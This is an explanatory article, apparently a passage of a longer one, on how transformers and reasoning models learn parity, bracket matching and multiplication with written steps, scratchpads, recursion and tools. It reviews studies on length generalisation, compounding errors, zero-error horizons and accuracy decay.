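|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each symbol the network writes depends on only two others, the last parity it wrote and the next input bit. It writes 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. A few short training strings contain all four cases of this rule.

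### One global decision or many local ones

Parity is hard to learn in a single pass because the answer is sensitive to every bit, but if a network writes out the steps, each step is sensitive to only two symbols. It could also use fewer, harder steps. For 100 bits, it could write the parities of ten blocks of ten bits and then the parity of those ten results, which takes 11 steps with a sensitivity of 10 each.

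Tracking five objects through swaps becomes local in the same way if the network writes the objects' current order after every swap. The TC0 limit on a single pass then no longer applies.

Written steps also help when the relevant positions are unknown. Suppose the label is the parity of 50 hidden positions out of 100. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose them, too many to search, and a learner that sees only the final answer can't tell when a guess is partly correct. Suppose the training examples also show the running parity after each relevant bit. The first value always equals one particular bit of the input, so the learner can find that bit by checking the 100 candidates. Each later value combines the previous one with one more bit, so the learner can find all 50 positions in 50 searches of at most 100 candidates each.

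Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive bounds on the error with and without written steps. For parity, their bound grows exponentially with the length of the string if the network answers in a single pass, but only linearly if it writes out its steps. They start from a hand-built transformer that averages the relevant bits and looks up the answer for each possible count, much as trained networks seem to do. They assume an idealised learner that fits the training data with weights no larger and no more sensitive to small shifts than those of the hand-built network. In their experiments, trained networks met this condition by a factor of about a hundred.

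These are upper limits, so an exponential bound does not prove that the error grows exponentially. The main terms of the single-pass bound grow only as the cube of the number of relevant bits. The exponential growth probably comes from another term, which covers the effect of larger weight shifts. Lintilhac and Shaikh call their formula for that term overly conservative. In one example with 20-bit strings and ten parities of two bits each, the full formula gives no guarantee with fewer than about two billion training examples. When they replaced the weight-shift term with a measured value, 8,192 examples were enough.

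### Finding the next bit

A network can learn the four cases perfectly and still fail on longer strings, because it also has to find the next bit. At step 73, for example, it needs bit 73. All 0s are identical, as are all 1s, so the network must locate this bit by its position, and its training may not have included positions that high. Zhou and colleagues' networks had the same problem when copying long strings of only two symbols.

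One remedy is to label the bits. If the input is `a1 b0 c1 d1 e0`, the network can write `a1 b1 c0 d1 e1`, where each letter is followed by the parity so far. After writing `c0`, it only has to find the letter `d` in the input, wherever it is. The column markers that helped Zhou and colleagues' networks add longer numbers worked similarly. However, the labels have to occur in training, so a network trained only on the letters up to `t` may fail at `u`.

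Another remedy is to write down everything that the next step needs. The network can write the unread part of the string together with the parity so far:

| Unread bits | Parity so far |
|---|---|
| 10110 | 0 |
| 0110 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| none | 1 |

The next bit to read is now always the first one on the last line. However, the network has to write about 5,000 symbols instead of 100 for a 100-bit string, and copy the unread bits without mistakes.

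Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) built this kind of restriction into the network in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They call the space for written steps a scratchpad. In their *inductive scratchpad*, the network writes a series of states separated by a marker. While writing each state, it can attend only to the question and the previous state. The position numbers start again with each state, so the fortieth state has the same position numbers as the second. The network therefore learns a single rule for getting from one state to the next, and solves longer problems by applying it more times.

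They found that well-chosen written steps can make a global task learnable, but that some formats for those steps don't work on unfamiliar inputs. On some arithmetic tasks, the inductive scratchpad worked on inputs up to six times as long as those in training, depending on how they formatted the input.

### Shortcuts through the written steps

Hiding old steps has a second advantage. A complete record of the calculation contains many values that the next step does not need, and some of them may predict the right answer during training. For example, if the last operation in every training example is adding zero, a network can copy the previous result instead of adding and still get that step right every time in training.

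*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing out nested calculations. One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary chain of thought writes all these steps in one growing text. A *recursive model* opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it and passes only the answer back. The text in which it squares 4 does not include the addition that follows.

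Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on both formats, using calculations of up to 595 symbols. With either format, the models were nearly perfect on new calculations of that size. Since the answer is a single digit, guessing is right about 10% of the time.

| Length, compared with the training limit | Full chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| up to the limit | at least 99.6% | at least 99.6% |
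| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the full text can, with a fixed number of extra layers, ignore everything outside the current subproblem and imitate the recursive model, so expressivity does not explain the difference. However, a simpler rule may fit the same training examples by using values that happen to be visible. They also prove that such a network can be right on every complete calculation from its training distribution and still get one of the subproblems wrong when it appears alone.

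The collapse in the middle column does not prove a shortcut by itself, because the longer texts also exceed the lengths the network was trained on, while most of the recursive model's separate texts stay short. The recursive model's drop in the last row is consistent with this, since some of its separate texts there were longer than any in training. The recursive format keeps irrelevant context out of the network's input but does not help with subproblems of a new size.

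### How errors add up

Even a network that has learned the correct step will sometimes make a mistake. If each step is correct with probability 99.9% and errors are independent, the chance of completing 500 steps without an error is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%.

The final answer does slightly better on parity, because a second error reverses the first. The answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, this happens after $n$ steps with probability

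$$\frac{1+(1-2\epsilon)^n}{2}$$

which gives 68% for 500 steps.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all right | 500 steps all right | Parity of 500 bits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 68% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

In the middle row, about one right answer in nine comes from a chain with at least two errors. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps were correct, particularly for a yes-or-no task. Errors cancel less easily in other tasks. A mistake in a bracket counter stays until an opposite mistake cancels it, and later mistakes will hardly ever restore the correct order of five objects. Cancellation can't explain why GPT-3 so often reached the right product after faulty steps in Dziri and colleagues' tests.

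Repeating each step and taking a majority vote reduces errors. With three independent attempts at 99.9% accuracy, the vote is wrong about three times in a million, and all 500 steps are correct 99.8% of the time. A run of a million steps would succeed only 5% of the time with three votes per step, but 99% of the time with five.

The technology company Cognizant (2025) reports completing a task of more than a million steps without an error in this way. Its system, MAKER, splits the task into single decisions, assigns each to a separate run of a language model given only the information it needs, and settles the result by voting. Voting only removes errors that vary between attempts, so it can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

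### The smallest inputs that GPT-5.2 got wrong

In January 2026, Sato looked for exactly such questions. Sato went through all inputs of a task in order of size until a model made a mistake, and calls the largest size without any mistake the *zero-error horizon*. GPT-5.2's horizons were short:

| Task | No errors up to | An error at the next size | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
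| Parity | 4 bits | `11000` | even | odd |
| Brackets | 10 brackets | `((((())))))` | not balanced | balanced |
| Multiplication | 126 × 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Fewest colours so that joined nodes differ | 4 nodes | 5 nodes with edges 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

The bracket string has five opening brackets and six closing ones, so it cannot balance. A rule that rejects every string of odd length would have classified it correctly. But the string is only one bracket away from balanced, so a rough impression of its shape would suggest the wrong answer.

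GPT-5.2 gave the answers in the table without a chain of thought. Sato's published commands set the model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero, and according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. Sato also tried the bracket string in the web version with reasoning on. GPT-5.2 still often called it balanced, but Sato gives no failure rate.

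A horizon shows where the first mistake occurs, not how common mistakes are. The parity horizon of 4 covers 30 strings, the bracket horizon of 10 covers 2,046, and the multiplication horizon covers 15,876 products. A model that was right on 99.9% of bracket strings, with errors scattered at random, would have only a 13% chance of getting all 2,046 right. Accuracy, however, can overstate a model's ability. Only 64 of those strings are balanced, so a model that always answered "not balanced" would score 97%, but its horizon would be 1 because it would fail on `()`.

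Sato used the same method to compare seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on multiplication. The two largest, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Errors also became more regular with model size. In the smallest model, 58% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 up to 100, compared with 90% in the largest. For 34 × 29, for example, the 32-billion model answered 1,006 instead of 986.

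Sato takes this as a sign that larger models move from memorising products to something like long multiplication. The smaller models' accuracy depended more on how often a product appeared in a large collection of web text, which supports the idea that they memorise products. The evidence that larger models do something like long multiplication is weaker, because an error that is a multiple of 10 only means that the model got the last digit right, which is the easiest one.

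OpenAI has released newer models since January 2026, and they may well get these strings right. Anyone can repeat the method with other strings to find where a new model's errors begin.

### Reasoning models on longer inputs

Models that reason at length before answering can handle much larger inputs, but their accuracy still falls as inputs grow. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Each model attempted 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes from 2 to 500, and could write up to 75,000 symbols per answer.

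They described the probability of success on an input of size $n$ by an exponential curve,

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting level, $p_\infty$ is the floor that accuracy approaches on very long inputs, and $\nu$ is the *decay scale*. When $n$ reaches $\nu$, about 37% of the original distance above the floor remains. The parity formula for independent errors has the same shape, with a floor of one half and a decay scale of about $1/(2\epsilon)$. The example with 99.9% accuracy per step has a decay scale of 500 bits.

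The measured scales, at the recommended temperature, were much shorter:

| Parameters | Parity, in bits | Brackets of three types, in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 81 | 42 |
| 14 billion | 57 | 39 |
| 32 billion | 42 | 45 |
| 70 billion | 103 | 34 |

If the largest model tracked parity bit by bit, and its accuracy fell from near 100% toward 50% as inputs got longer, a scale of 103 would correspond to an error rate of about 0.5% per bit. The model would be right about 68% of the time on 103 bits.

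Laber and colleagues conclude that larger models can solve larger problems, with diminishing returns. Their results for adding up a list of numbers support this well, since the scale rises steadily from 26 numbers in the smallest model to 363 in the largest. The parity and bracket figures do not rise steadily, and for both tasks the data are compatible with no growth at all. These figures come from a curve that gives each model its own floor, which fits the two tasks much better than a shared floor. On brackets, the floor was near zero for the smaller models, because they often failed to give any answer, and near 50% for the larger ones. So the larger models did better on brackets, but on long strings this was mostly because they guessed where the smaller models gave no answer.

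The analysis assumes an exponential shape, and a good fit does not prove that models fail one independent step at a time. When a parity string doubled in length, the correct answers became only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long, which suggests that the models did not simply write one step per bit. They may have grouped several bits into one step, or a large part of each answer may have been introduction and checking that did not depend on the string. For strings of about 120 bits, correct answers were roughly 1,400 to 8,300 symbols long, depending on the model.

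The bracket test also contained an accidental shortcut. Laber and colleagues made each invalid string by deleting one bracket from a valid one, so every invalid string had an odd length and every valid one an even length. A model could have scored perfectly by checking whether the length was odd or even. Laber and colleagues argue that the models did not do this, since nearly all the larger models' answers mention a stack. The low scores on long strings make their claim more plausible.

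Some reasoning models stop following the exact procedure when a problem gets too large. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a formal grammar, which is a list of replacement rules, and asked whether it could produce a given string. For example, the rules S → A B, A → `x` and B → `y` can turn S into `xy` but not `yx`. Bracket matching is a special case with a very small grammar, whereas Petty and colleagues generated new random grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 symbols.

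The standard algorithm works out which grammar symbols can produce each stretch of the string, from the shortest to the longest. It tries every way of splitting a stretch in two and checks which rules join the parts. A string of 50 symbols has 1,275 stretches and 20,825 splits, so with 500 joining rules the algorithm makes about ten million checks. A model could skip many of these, but in general the number of steps it needs still grows linearly with the size of the grammar and faster than linearly with the length of the string.

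Petty and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but the accuracy of all eight fell to nearly 50% on the larger grammars, even though the invalid strings were random sequences of the grammar's symbols, which are easier to reject than valid strings with a small change. The reasoning models also wrote less as the problems became harder, when they should have written much more. Where Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning, they saw models switch from a correct procedure to wrong heuristics and guesses. Since o3 and o4-mini do not show their full reasoning, a user would see only a confident yes or no.

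A chain of thought therefore lets a model apply the exact rule but does not guarantee that it will follow the rule to the end. The models in this test are now old, and newer ones may follow the rule for more steps, but the task will still require just as many.

### Letting a computer carry out the steps

A language model with access to a computer can write the procedure once and leave the repetition to the machine. In the programming language Python, the parity of a string `s` takes one line:

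```
s.count("1") % 2
```

Bracket matching with one type of bracket takes a few more:

```
depth = 0
for c in s:
    depth += 1 if c == "(" else -1
    if depth < 0:
        break
valid = (depth == 0)
```

Multiplication is `a * b`, since Python handles whole numbers of any length. These programs are exact on every input that fits into the computer's memory. The number of symbols the model writes no longer depends on the size of the problem. If the model gets each symbol right with probability 99.9%, a program of 20 symbols is correct 98% of the time, whether the input has 50 bits or 50 million.

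The gain disappears if the model has to copy the input into the program. A model that copies 500 bits with 99.9% accuracy per bit gets the whole string right 61% of the time and the parity right 68% of the time, the same as if it had calculated the parity itself with the same accuracy per bit. The program needs to read the input directly, for instance from a file.

Choosing the right program is the harder part, because a program can also be a heuristic. The line `s.count("(") == s.count(")")` runs without errors at any length, but it always accepts the unbalanced string `())(()`. GPT-5 wrote a correct test for primes, a familiar concept, but only heuristics for brackets in an unfamiliar encoding.

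*Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models asked to build automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states, from descriptions of which strings to accept. The models scored between 84% and 90% on familiar tasks, and accuracy fell by 30% to 64% on new ones. Typical errors were misreading a condition or mishandling an instruction to repeat something zero or more times. Hints helped the models correct shallow mistakes but did not reliably repair an automaton whose overall structure was wrong. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first did not remove the errors.

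A wrong program is at least easier to detect than a wrong rule inside a network. Anyone can read the program and test it on thousands of short inputs for which a slower, simpler method gives the right answer. For brackets, one could take every string of up to 20 symbols, repeatedly delete `()`, and check whether the program accepts only the strings that end up empty, and all of them. There are about two million such strings, few enough for a computer to check easily, and the test would immediately expose the counting rule. Passing it doesn't prove that a program is correct at every length, but when the program is this short, a reader can usually complete the proof.

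The model also has to use the tool. Sato notes that a model with a calculator would have an unlimited horizon on multiplication if it called the calculator every time, but that it may work out small products itself and make mistakes there. It may also avoid calls to save space or time in a long task, or misuse the result. For example, 127 × 82 doesn't look hard and the wrong answer 10,314 is plausible, so a model that calls the calculator only when a problem seems hard could easily get this one wrong.

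Developers can take this choice away from the model. One setting in OpenAI's interface lets the model choose whether to call a tool, and another forces it to call one. Forcing a call ensures that some program runs, but the model still has to write the correct program and give it the correct input.
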